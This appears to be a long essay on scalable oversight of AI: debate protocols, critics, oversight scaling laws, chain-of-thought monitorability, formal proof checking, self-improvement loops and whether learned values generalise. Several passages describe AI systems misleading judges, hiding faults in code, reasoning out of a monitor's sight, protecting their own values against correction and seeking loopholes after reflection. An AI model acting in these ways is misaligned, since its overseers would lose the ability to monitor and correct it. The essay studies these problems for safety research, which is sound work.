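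The judge has to decide alone whether a reported flaw is real and whether it matters, since accepting every criticism would leave the judging to the critic. If the critic is rewarded for convincing the judge, it has the same incentive to mislead as the models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval. A lack of criticism is also hard to interpret, because the work may be good or the critic may have missed a problem.

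Critics can introduce a new concept to the judge, which hiring more raters of the same kind cannot do. A judge who has never thought about hidden faults may understand them at once after watching a repaired program fail. In Lang and Forré's terms, the criticism adds a feature to what the judge believes about the behavior, and the judge's existing dislike of failing programs then applies to that feature.

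### What debate promises

Debate gives the criticized system a chance to reply and rewards each side for winning. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about human-moderated debate, describes the hope that every answer people rely on will eventually rest on something a person fully understood. But in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software example, the person understands only one narrow claim about a library.

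The formal version combines debate with decomposition. Suppose one debater reports the result of a calculation with about a million steps and claims that both halves of the calculation are correct. The opponent chooses a half to challenge, and the first debater splits it again. After twenty rounds, a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

The judge needs to check only one step if both debaters play perfectly. A wrong result contains a mistake, so the opponent can keep choosing the half that contains it until the judge is looking at the mistake. If the result is correct, there is no mistake to find, and the judge will confirm whichever step remains. Honest debaters therefore win on either side. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning an amount that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, could settle any problem in the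 class PSPACE this way. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

This result is attractive when a system has developed concepts that its judge lacks. The judge doesn't need to understand even most of the argument, as long as the debaters can connect it to claims the judge can check. But the proof assumes that the judge answers the final question correctly and that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

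### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

When debaters have limited abilities, a dishonest one can split an easy question into hard parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, which can be far too hard for either debater to find. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes, and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. This debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest opponent has run the test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but doesn't know which to challenge.

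If each round offers ten ranges and only one contains a factor, a random choice finds it one time in ten. The chance of choosing correctly six rounds in a row is one in a million, so the judge almost always ends up looking at a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, so the problem is not limited to prime numbers. An honest argument can be just as long, and its opponent can also claim that a mistake must be hidden somewhere. In either case, the judge hears two debaters disagree about whether a long argument contains an error, while every step anyone checks looks fine.

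In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate that avoids the problem by having the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. In the software example, the debater would document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. This is safer, but it gives up much of what made debate attractive, and it would take the most work for arguments that rely most on the system's own concepts.

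### Betting on where the flaw is

In 2025, the same three researchers introduced prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, still supports its answer with several claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

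Let p be the estimator's probability for a claim, and let z be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A prover who said that p was too low receives z − p, and one who said it was too high receives p − z. The estimator receives the opposite amount. In the last round, z comes from the human judge. In earlier rounds, it comes from the estimator's probabilities for the next set of claims, so the prover can gain if those probabilities are inconsistent with p.

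Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, each saying that a different range contains no factor. Exactly one claim is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still give a 100% chance that one is false. If the prover picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. It gains nothing on average because it can't tell which claim is false either.

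Suppose the number is prime but the estimator insists that it is not. To be consistent, the estimator must doubt the ten claims by a total of at least 100 percentage points. An honest prover can therefore pick the claim with the most doubt, say that its probability is too low, and gain at least 0.1. With a thousand claims, though, the estimator could spread its doubt so thinly that the prover would be guaranteed only 0.001.

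For this reason, the protocol requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing between true and false whenever each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of doing so. An argument that needs all of its q claims to be true can have a ρ as large as q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4, and it stays about the same however many studies there are. To deny the conclusion, an estimator would have to doubt at least one study by at least 25 percentage points, which gives an honest prover a large error to point out.

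Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest prover who eventually catches the estimator gains more than it lost earlier. If the debate has d levels and the prover knows the answers, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, however powerful. Against any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and keeps the prover's average reward to

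P/ρ^(d+1) + η

where P is how often the prover's answers are correct and η is a small allowance for error. Provers who often give wrong answers therefore earn less. With ρ = 4 and five levels, trainers would need on the order of 1,000 debates (4⁵) to get a useful signal. Challenging one of ten claims at random at each of five levels would take about 100,000.

### What the new protocol assumes

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the original main theorem and fixed it by changing the definition of stability. The corrected result is an advance, but it depends on several conditions that may be hard to meet.

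A prover with a correct answer can still lose if every argument it can find is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot tell true conclusions from false ones when the arguments are unstable, and rejecting both is safer. They suggest leaving mathematical proofs to automatic proof checkers, since proofs are often unstable in this way: one bad step can ruin them. A system in training might also have a sound insight, in concepts of its own, that it can support only with an unstable argument. The reward would then discourage the system from using the insight. Rejecting unstable arguments protects people from being persuaded of false conclusions, but it also limits what they can learn from the system.

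The prover also has to know the answer to every claim, which rules out hunches like the doctor's. The computation the estimator needs grows with 2^(3q), so each extra claim in a round multiplies this term by eight. Arguments therefore need few claims per round, although evidence is often most robust when there is a lot of it. Finally, the proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one using the true answers. Trainers don't have those answers for the questions that matter most, so they would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator.

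None of this corrects a judge who is wrong in the last round. If the judge believes that hidden faults are harmless, that round will favor the debater who agrees. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems that future protocols should address. A debater can sometimes get around such an error by continuing the argument until it reaches something the judge does care about, such as customers losing money when the program fails. It is much less clear how a debater could do this when the question is how much chimpanzees matter. Debaters could settle many facts about chimpanzee minds, and the judge would still have to make a value judgment. Hearing both sides might well improve that judgment, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

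### When the system is much more capable than the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, cite earlier experiments with language models as debaters and judges, in which interacting with a stronger model could make a judge more accurate. They wanted to know how well such help works as the gap in ability between the judge and the stronger model grows.

Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. In the first game, the overseer judges a debate about a question with a known answer. In the second, it looks for a hidden fault in a program. The third is the party game Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify one secret enemy. In the fourth, the overseer tries to keep a fictional AI system under control while a third model narrates what happens.

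Each model received an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players, for each role in each game. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 9% when 400 points behind, and 1% when 800 points behind.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they estimated from people's votes between chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, rise steadily, and flatten again once the model played perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game broadly followed this pattern.

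In the debate game, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This held on three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth neither role improved much. These results give hope that judges can keep up. In the hidden-fault game, general ability helped the side hiding the fault more than it helped the overseer. However, the stronger models' advantage was mainly in producing programs that worked as required. When the programs worked, overseers caught the faults of stronger models about as often as those of weaker ones.

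The models were playing assigned roles, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people, so the exact ratings matter less than the difference between games. Whether a judge can keep up seems to depend heavily on the task. A developer who finds that debate works well for factual questions should test it again before relying on it for code. The debate game also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, which may not hold for advanced systems that share an interest in the outcome.

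### Teaching people what the system knows

Developers could try to teach the judge new concepts, instead of connecting a system's conclusions to concepts the judge already has. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that reached superhuman strength by learning only from games against itself.

The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to particular plans, preferring those that used as little of the network as possible. They kept a concept only if it contained something that the network's activity in human games did not, and if another AI system could learn it from examples. They then made puzzles from chess positions that illustrated each concept.

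Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same positions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
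|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the grandmasters improved from about 13 correct answers to 24, out of 52. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

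Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces over winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but considered and rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player had not learned the concept. They also noticed that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move when commenting on the new puzzles and then chose a different one, perhaps out of habit.

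The study was small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. It had no comparison group that practiced without AlphaZero's analysis, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Still, all four grandmasters improved, and they described some of the ideas as new or unnatural. The study is fairly good evidence that experts can learn at least some concepts that a system developed without human help.

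The conditions were favorable, however, because the pupils were among the best players in the world and many of AlphaZero's ideas combined familiar chess concepts in unfamiliar ways. The scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero, whereas a judge has to recognize when the system is wrong. This matters less in chess, where the rules determine who wins. If people agreed more with an AI system's ethical advice after the system had taught them, it would be hard to tell whether they had learned something or just been persuaded. Researchers could include cases where they know the system is mistaken and see whether its pupils notice.

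### Reading the system's concepts and reasoning

Schut and colleagues could teach AlphaZero's concepts because they had found a way to extract them. Researchers are developing similar tools for language models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on a "lens", a mathematical map that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may represent Texas before it answers, and a good lens would reveal this. Their lens groups similar patterns of activity and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses.

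A judge with such a tool might discover that a system had represented a hidden fault while writing a reassuring summary. But the lens produces existing words, so a concept that nobody has named might not appear at all, or might appear only as a loose collection of related words that the judge would still have to interpret.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted its focus from explaining neural networks completely to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that tools that inspect a model's internal activity are becoming more urgent because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move toward practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

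A simpler way to follow a model's thinking is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This might show a judge how an unfamiliar concept led to a conclusion. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) considered this form of oversight promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile.

There are signs that they were right. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems easy to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In particular, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6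 Astra can do this with problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while earlier models could do it with problems that take those students about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, reporting that models that predict text better also reason better without writing the reasoning down. This complicates co-adaptation, because the same improvement in prediction that gives a system better concepts also lets it use them more in reasoning that the judge cannot see.

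Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for written reasoning that carried information about their final output. Monitorability improved in all three models they tried this on, each of which had become harder to monitor. Their method needs no labels and no monitor, so it doesn't teach a model to satisfy a particular reader. But it doesn't ensure that the reader shares the model's concepts, just as a page of physics can be very informative about the answer and still mean nothing to most people.

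### Judges that train the next judges

If people cannot keep up directly, they might train a slightly more capable AI system that can judge the next one, and so on. Each judge would then face only a small gap. This is the gradualist argument applied to judges. Engels and colleagues calculated when such a chain should work. The chain succeeds only if every judge in it succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

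Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first judge in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating, both as judge and as opponent. Suppose also that a judge has some advantage over an equally capable opponent, perhaps because checking is easier than deceiving. The Elo formula then gives the following chances for chains of equal steps.

| Judge's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
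|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

Small steps help a lot when judging is easier than deceiving, but only up to a point, because each extra step is another chance to fail. When the judge has no advantage over an equally able deceiver, extra steps make matters worse. The gradualist therefore needs to show both that the steps are small and that the judge has this advantage.

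Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their four games to estimate how well the best chain would do when the final system was 400 points more capable than the first judge. The chance of success was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden faults, 9.4% for the simulated control problem and 51.7% for debate, where a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates were even lower for stronger systems. Engels and colleagues extrapolated these figures from single-step games, and better methods could improve them, but they are far below the reliability that people expect of aircraft or nuclear reactors.

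Repeating the process adds to the risk. If each generation of judges had an independent 1% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding one would fall to half after about 69 generations. With a 10% chance per generation, it would take about seven.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real failures are unlikely to be independent. Random mistakes can fade along a chain, especially if something filters the labels at each step, as in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiments. But if the first judge lacks a concept, each student may copy the resulting errors from its teacher, and those errors could remain intact even after a hundred very small steps.

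A more capable judge may, on the other hand, discover faults that an earlier one missed. If it learned during pretraining about hidden faults, and training on the earlier judge's scores did not remove its concern about them, it could report the faults it found and people could correct the earlier scores. People could also spend weeks judging a small random sample of cases and compare their verdicts with the latest judge's. If the disagreement grew, they would have reason to stop and find out which side was wrong. Developers could also plant known faults for every judge in the chain to find, so that at least some of the answers didn't depend on the previous judge's verdicts, but they could plant only the kinds of fault they already understood.

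## When no outside judge can follow

Developers can plant only the faults they understand, and critics and debaters can help only a judge who can recognize a fault when shown it. Suppose an AI system designs a power grid using concepts that nobody has managed to learn, and neither people nor their AI assistants can tell whether the design is good. Their scores would then not reliably push the system's values in any direction. Some checks would still work because they don't require anyone to understand the design.

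### Checking a proof without understanding it

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language and have a program called a proof assistant check that every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, works the same way whether a proof uses centuries-old concepts or ones its author has just invented.

In October 2026, OpenAI used Lean to check a surprising result, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The problem 3-SAT gives a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each involving three of them, and asks whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some constant c > 0 for which every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's AI found a method that takes roughly

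2^(K · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where K is another constant. Dividing the exponent by n leaves K · log log n / √(log n), which shrinks toward zero as n grows and so eventually falls below any c. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, which also refutes the hypothesis.

Two days after the announcement, Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs meant to be simple rather than to give the best bound. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simpler refutation. People could therefore come to understand this result, but they didn't have to do so before relying on it.

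People, too, can check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a proof by Johan Håstad. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

In mathematics, checking whether a proof is valid is enough for training. A valid proof scores higher than an invalid one however strange its concepts are, so feedback can still separate good work from bad when no human can follow the proof.

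### What a checker leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. For Anthropic's own published refutation of the hypothesis, AI models wrote the Lean proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed version, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The theorem is not in doubt, but the comparison required judgment, and if a model misreads a definition, its copies may misread it the same way. For an earlier set of results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, staff helped formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

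Even exact ideas can be hard to formalize. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a short calculation that combines a few simple operations. A computer can obviously do this quickly, so he didn't mention it when he explained the proof in 2025. But proving it in Lean, for a standard mathematical model of a computer, is very complicated. He added that OpenAI had just released a Lean proof of a much harder result in the same area, so this obstacle may not last long.

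It is much harder to state what makes an outcome good. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts numbers and asks for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The company can fix the mistake by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. But nobody knows how to write a complete set of requirements for "this advice will leave the person better off" or "this power grid is good for the people who depend on it".

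Where people can state exactly what they want, a checker may be a far better judge than a rater. A proof that a program gives the right output for every input rules out hidden faults in that output. But like the judge who couldn't tell repairs from cover-ups, the checker can't distinguish between two programs that both meet the stated requirements, and it misses the same differences every time. It also can't choose the requirements. It could confirm that a carbon-14 stone is a diamond under a given definition, but it couldn't settle the original question of which definition to use.

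### Learning from one's own judgments

A system might also judge its own work. Quintin Pope, the shard theorist, says that to improve by itself in some field, a learner has to be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. Such a learner can produce many outputs, score them, and train on the best. It can keep improving until it reaches the limit of its judgment, which may also improve as it learns.

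Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, describes open-ended learning as a loop of generation, selection and accumulation, in which the learner comes up with new ideas, keeps the better ones, and builds on them. AlphaZero did this by playing chess against itself. The rules determined who won, and its weights stored what it learned. Mathematicians also learn this way. A group of them shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them any new data.

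The result of training depends heavily on which outputs the system selects. Suppose 30% of a system's software repairs are real, and it accepts 90% of the real ones and 20% of the others. Each round of training on the accepted repairs multiplies the odds that a repair is real by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The share of real repairs rises to 66% after one round, 90% after two and 98% after three.

Suppose the system starts with the earlier mixture of 30% real repairs, 50% cover-ups and 20% programs that still crash. It accepts 90% of the real repairs, 95% of the cover-ups and 5% of the crashing programs. After one round, the share of real repairs rises to 36%, because most of the crashing programs have gone. But each round builds on what the last one accepted, so the slightly higher acceptance rate for cover-ups compounds. After ten rounds, the share of real repairs has fallen to 26%, and nearly all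 the rest are cover-ups.

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available AI models lacked this loop. They could reason at length about a problem, but he did not think anyone knew how to keep improving their weights without limit, as AlphaZero's training had done. This view now needs some revision. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. Its AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it attempted, but it clearly generated many new ideas and selected some that worked.

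Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested a similar ability in AI research. They gave models eight open-ended problems and measured how well each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. They compared the models with the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. A model that reaches the same score with half the experimental computing counts as twice as efficient. Between 2023 and December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled about every three months. Final scores relative to the experts, regardless of the computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

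Generation and selection are therefore much stronger than they were when Byrnes wrote. The evidence on accumulation is weaker, because TasteVal does not measure whether a model permanently retains what it learns during a project. Some accumulation clearly happens in other ways. Reinforcement learning stores successful methods in a model's weights, and developers can train later models on earlier models' proofs and papers. In both cases developers still decide what to train on, so they have a chance to interrupt the loop.

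In both of these examples, something outside the model helped with selection. A proof either works or doesn't, and an experiment produces a result that the model did not choose. A model has no comparable check on whether it has given too little weight to a chimpanzee's suffering.

### What anchors an AI judge

When no experiment or proof can settle a question, developers often evaluate an AI judge by whether it agrees with people. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses this standard to test how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the proposals, experienced researchers rated them, and Anthropic concentrated on cases where the researchers agreed. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a human researcher agrees with the benchmark's preferred choice about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, agreed 60% of the time when it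 reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. Guessing would give 50%.

This standard makes sense for testing whether a model has caught up with human judgment. But if a model recognized the value of a proposal that the researchers had all misunderstood, its choice would count as an error. The standard also can't be applied when people have no considered opinion for the model to agree with.

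A copy of the system in training could judge such cases, but it would probably share many of the system's errors. Suppose the system overlooks a fault in 20% of its programs, and a reviewer also misses 20% of faults. The chance that both overlook a fault is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

where p is 0.2 and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, ρ is 0 and only 4% of the programs get through with a fault. If ρ is 0.9, about 18% do, so the reviewer has barely helped. Ten independent reviewers would all miss a given fault about once in ten million times. Ten reviewers with identical blind spots would miss it as often as one does.

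A written constitution helps in cases that people understand, because its words stay the same while the judge's weights change, and people can compare the judge's verdicts with it. But the judge interprets the constitution using its own concepts. If its concept of honesty has narrowed to "say nothing that a reader would catch as false", it will approve misleading answers and cite the rule about honesty as its reason. De Blanc's agent had a similar problem, because its utility function stayed exactly the same while the concepts it needed changed.

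Ordinary language provides some protection. A model that keeps learning to predict new human writing has to keep track of how people use the word "honest", so its concept of honesty probably won't drift far in situations that people write about. Developers could also have two models with different training data apply the same rule to the same case. If the models disagree, the rule probably leaves something open, but they may also agree because both learned the same mistake from people. And ordinary usage gives them little to go on when nobody has discussed the question.

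### Whether values extend further than skills

A system may not need a judge everywhere if the values it has learned still work in unfamiliar situations. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that they usually should, because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. The idea came from a guess, in a paper on language model training, that a reward model usually generalizes better than the policy it trains.

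Millidge points out that developers can often build a reward model by adding a small network, or even a single layer, to a large language model. This suggests that the large model already has most of the concepts it needs to judge behavior. It can learn them from text, since people love to discuss their values. Acting well is harder than judging behavior. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Millidge thinks very few of adults' problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones.

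Pope likewise argues that a mind's preferences extend further than its skills. Someone can want a disease cured without knowing how to cure it, and the wish applies to treatments nobody has invented yet. This is a good reason to think a value can survive many changes in how a system pursues it. The argument applies best when the new concepts are about methods. If they change what counts as a disease, the wish itself needs some interpretation.

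Millidge also thinks that judges can handle uncertainty more easily than agents can. A judge that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, and the system will usually be fine. But a judge that lacks a concept may not be unsure. Millidge accepts that a policy optimized directly against a reward model may find weaknesses in it, especially if the policy is much more capable than the reward model. He leaves open how developers should instill values in a system and which values they should choose.

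Soares takes the opposite view in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), arguing that capabilities generalize better than alignment. He expects some team eventually to build a system whose abilities extend far beyond its training but whose good behavior does not. Researchers call this a sharp left turn.

Part of this disagreement is about what has to generalize. Most of Millidge's evidence concerns a system's ability to recognize good outcomes, and many of his opponents accept that a capable system could do this. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a forum post, argues that neural networks' bias toward simple solutions helps intelligent behavior carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behavior, and denies that the main obstacle is a system misunderstanding what its supervisors want. A simple rule that correctly adds a million pairs of numbers is almost certainly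 addition, but "help people" and "do what people will approve of" are both fairly simple and could agree on a million examples and still differ on the next.

The evidence on how far good dispositions carry over is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested extra training on documents meant to make a model more aligned. The training affected the model's behavior in situations close to the training material, but the effect faded in less similar ones. On more realistic tests of chat and agent work, models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as models trained on misaligned ones. OpenAI calls these early negative results and remains hopeful about other versions of the method. Anthropic's training on documents about its constitution had more lasting effects, and when Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded beneficial behavior, behavior also improved in many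 other areas. How far a value extends therefore seems to depend heavily on how the system acquired it.

### Systems that protect their own values

Turner's diamond story gives another reason to expect values to last. The system would avoid any update it expected to lead to fewer diamonds. Turner imagines it testing updates on isolated copies of itself and restoring a backup if its values have drifted. The system would have some advantages over human trainers, since it could read its own weights and its successors would be modified versions of itself.

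Turner argues by analogy that the system would not want to look for ways to trick its own diamond concept. If you want to spend time with friends, you could look for a way to become falsely convinced that you were with them, but you wouldn't want to, because you can see that you would really be alone and daydreaming.

This argument is persuasive about sudden changes that the system can foresee, but gradual changes are harder to catch. Suppose the system rejects any update that changes more than 1% of its verdicts on a large set of test cases. If each accepted update changes a random 1% of them, about 63% of the verdicts will have changed at least once after a hundred updates. The system could compare itself with its original version instead, but the original version would have to judge cases that involve concepts it never had, and people have the same trouble when they try to judge the system.

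A system would protect a mistaken value in the same way, even when its trainers had noticed the mistake. So developers who are unsure they instilled the right values may prefer a system that accepts correction, although it will also accept bad corrections from a judge who can't understand the system.

### What reflection might change

Soares thinks that doing important research could itself change a system's aims. He explained why in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky that began in late 2022 and that Karnofsky summarized in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. They considered a deliberately mild form of training, in which a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 learns to predict text so well that it can predict the work of an alignment researcher named Alice, even on unsolved problems. About ten episodes of reinforcement learning then direct it to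 act as Alice would. Both agreed that a fully faithful imitation of her should be safe.

Soares doubts that the imitation would be faithful in the ways that matter. To predict Alice's research, the model has to learn habits that are useful for almost any goal, such as gaining general understanding and removing obstacles. It has less need to learn exactly why she behaves decently. Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but neither would a prudent person who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, so either motive predicts her behavior. When the system later works far outside its training, it can notice and correct flaws in its research habits because they slow it down, but it may miss flaws in its decency because those need not slow it down.

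One of the habits is reflection. A researcher whose plan has failed may have to ask, "What am I actually trying to do here and why?" Soares thinks it is hard to separate asking this from reconsidering the goal. A person might start out caring about one thing, think through what it implies, and decide that they really care about something else. A system could do the same, and there may be no particular reason to expect people to like what it decides.

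One reader of the discussion describes spending several weeks trying to prove a mathematical claim, concluding that it was false, and then having to ask what the claim had been for and how else to get the same benefit. An AI system could face a similar situation if people ask it to work out how to keep AI systems open to correction and it finds that the idea is impossible as originally stated. If it then asks why it wanted this and how else to get what it wants, it may look for loopholes, most likely where its learned goal differs from the intended one.

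The same reader gives the argument less weight than Soares does, because research may depend more on finding useful new ideas than on abandoning bad ones. Another reader objects that top scientists don't seem to have done an unusual amount of self-reflection, and that few of them are crazy. Karnofsky accepts that the danger is possible but thinks it much less likely than Soares, who was about 85% confident. In Karnofsky's view, the system only has to avoid obviously terrible actions, which is a fairly low bar. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even alien motivations might be reliable enough outside training, but that depending on them to stop a system smarter than people from seeking power would be extremely dangerous.

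In 2022 this dispute rested mostly on intuitions. Now that AI systems solve open problems, researchers could test it. They could give a system a long project whose original approach is certain to fail, then compare the system's priorities before and after it finds a new approach. The comparison could only use choices that people can judge, so it could not rule out changes in other choices, but a large change in familiar cases would support Soares's view.

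### Endorsing a process instead of a result

Byrnes's loop adds to the difficulty because it can repeat. Each round may leave the system with new concepts built from the previous round's, without any new data from people. The gradualist argument would need good feedback after each of these changes, including those that happen while the system is reflecting between updates.

Byrnes concedes that there would be no sharp left turn if AI systems always had essentially the same ontology, abilities and ways of thinking as their supervisors, and the supervisors kept realigning them at every step. Alignment could still fail for other reasons, including poor coordination among people. So Byrnes accepts much of the gradualist's mechanism, but he mainly objects to the assumption that supervisors can keep up.

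He doubts that assumption. A system that learns by itself can make discoveries far beyond its training data, and may make them quickly. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength within days, but grandmasters needed carefully chosen examples to learn a few of its ideas. Other AI systems might share the learner's ontology and supervise it, but people would then need a reason to trust the supervisors' values.

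Byrnes also describes how developers could endorse a process by which the system's values change and accept whatever values result, without having to foresee them. Parents do something like this when they teach their children to think for themselves. One participant in Karnofsky's discussion similarly compares AI to future generations, whose values will also change as they reflect, but expects misaligned AI to diverge more drastically or in worse ways.

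This option suits questions such as how much chimpanzees matter, because nobody has to supply an answer in advance. Developers could judge the process by features they already understand, such as whether the system looks for objections to its conclusions and whether people can reverse a change. They could also test the process on history, for example by training a model only on text written before 1800, letting it reflect on the morality of its time, and seeing whether it reaches conclusions that people came to later and still endorse.

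If small differences in how a system resolves its conflicts have large effects, as Soares expects, two equally reasonable processes could lead to very different values. Developers could run the same process many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results diverge. If the results varied widely, endorsing the process would be like drawing the system's values at random. If every run produced the same values and people found them repellent, the developers would have to decide whether the system had understood something they had missed or they had been wrong to trust the process.
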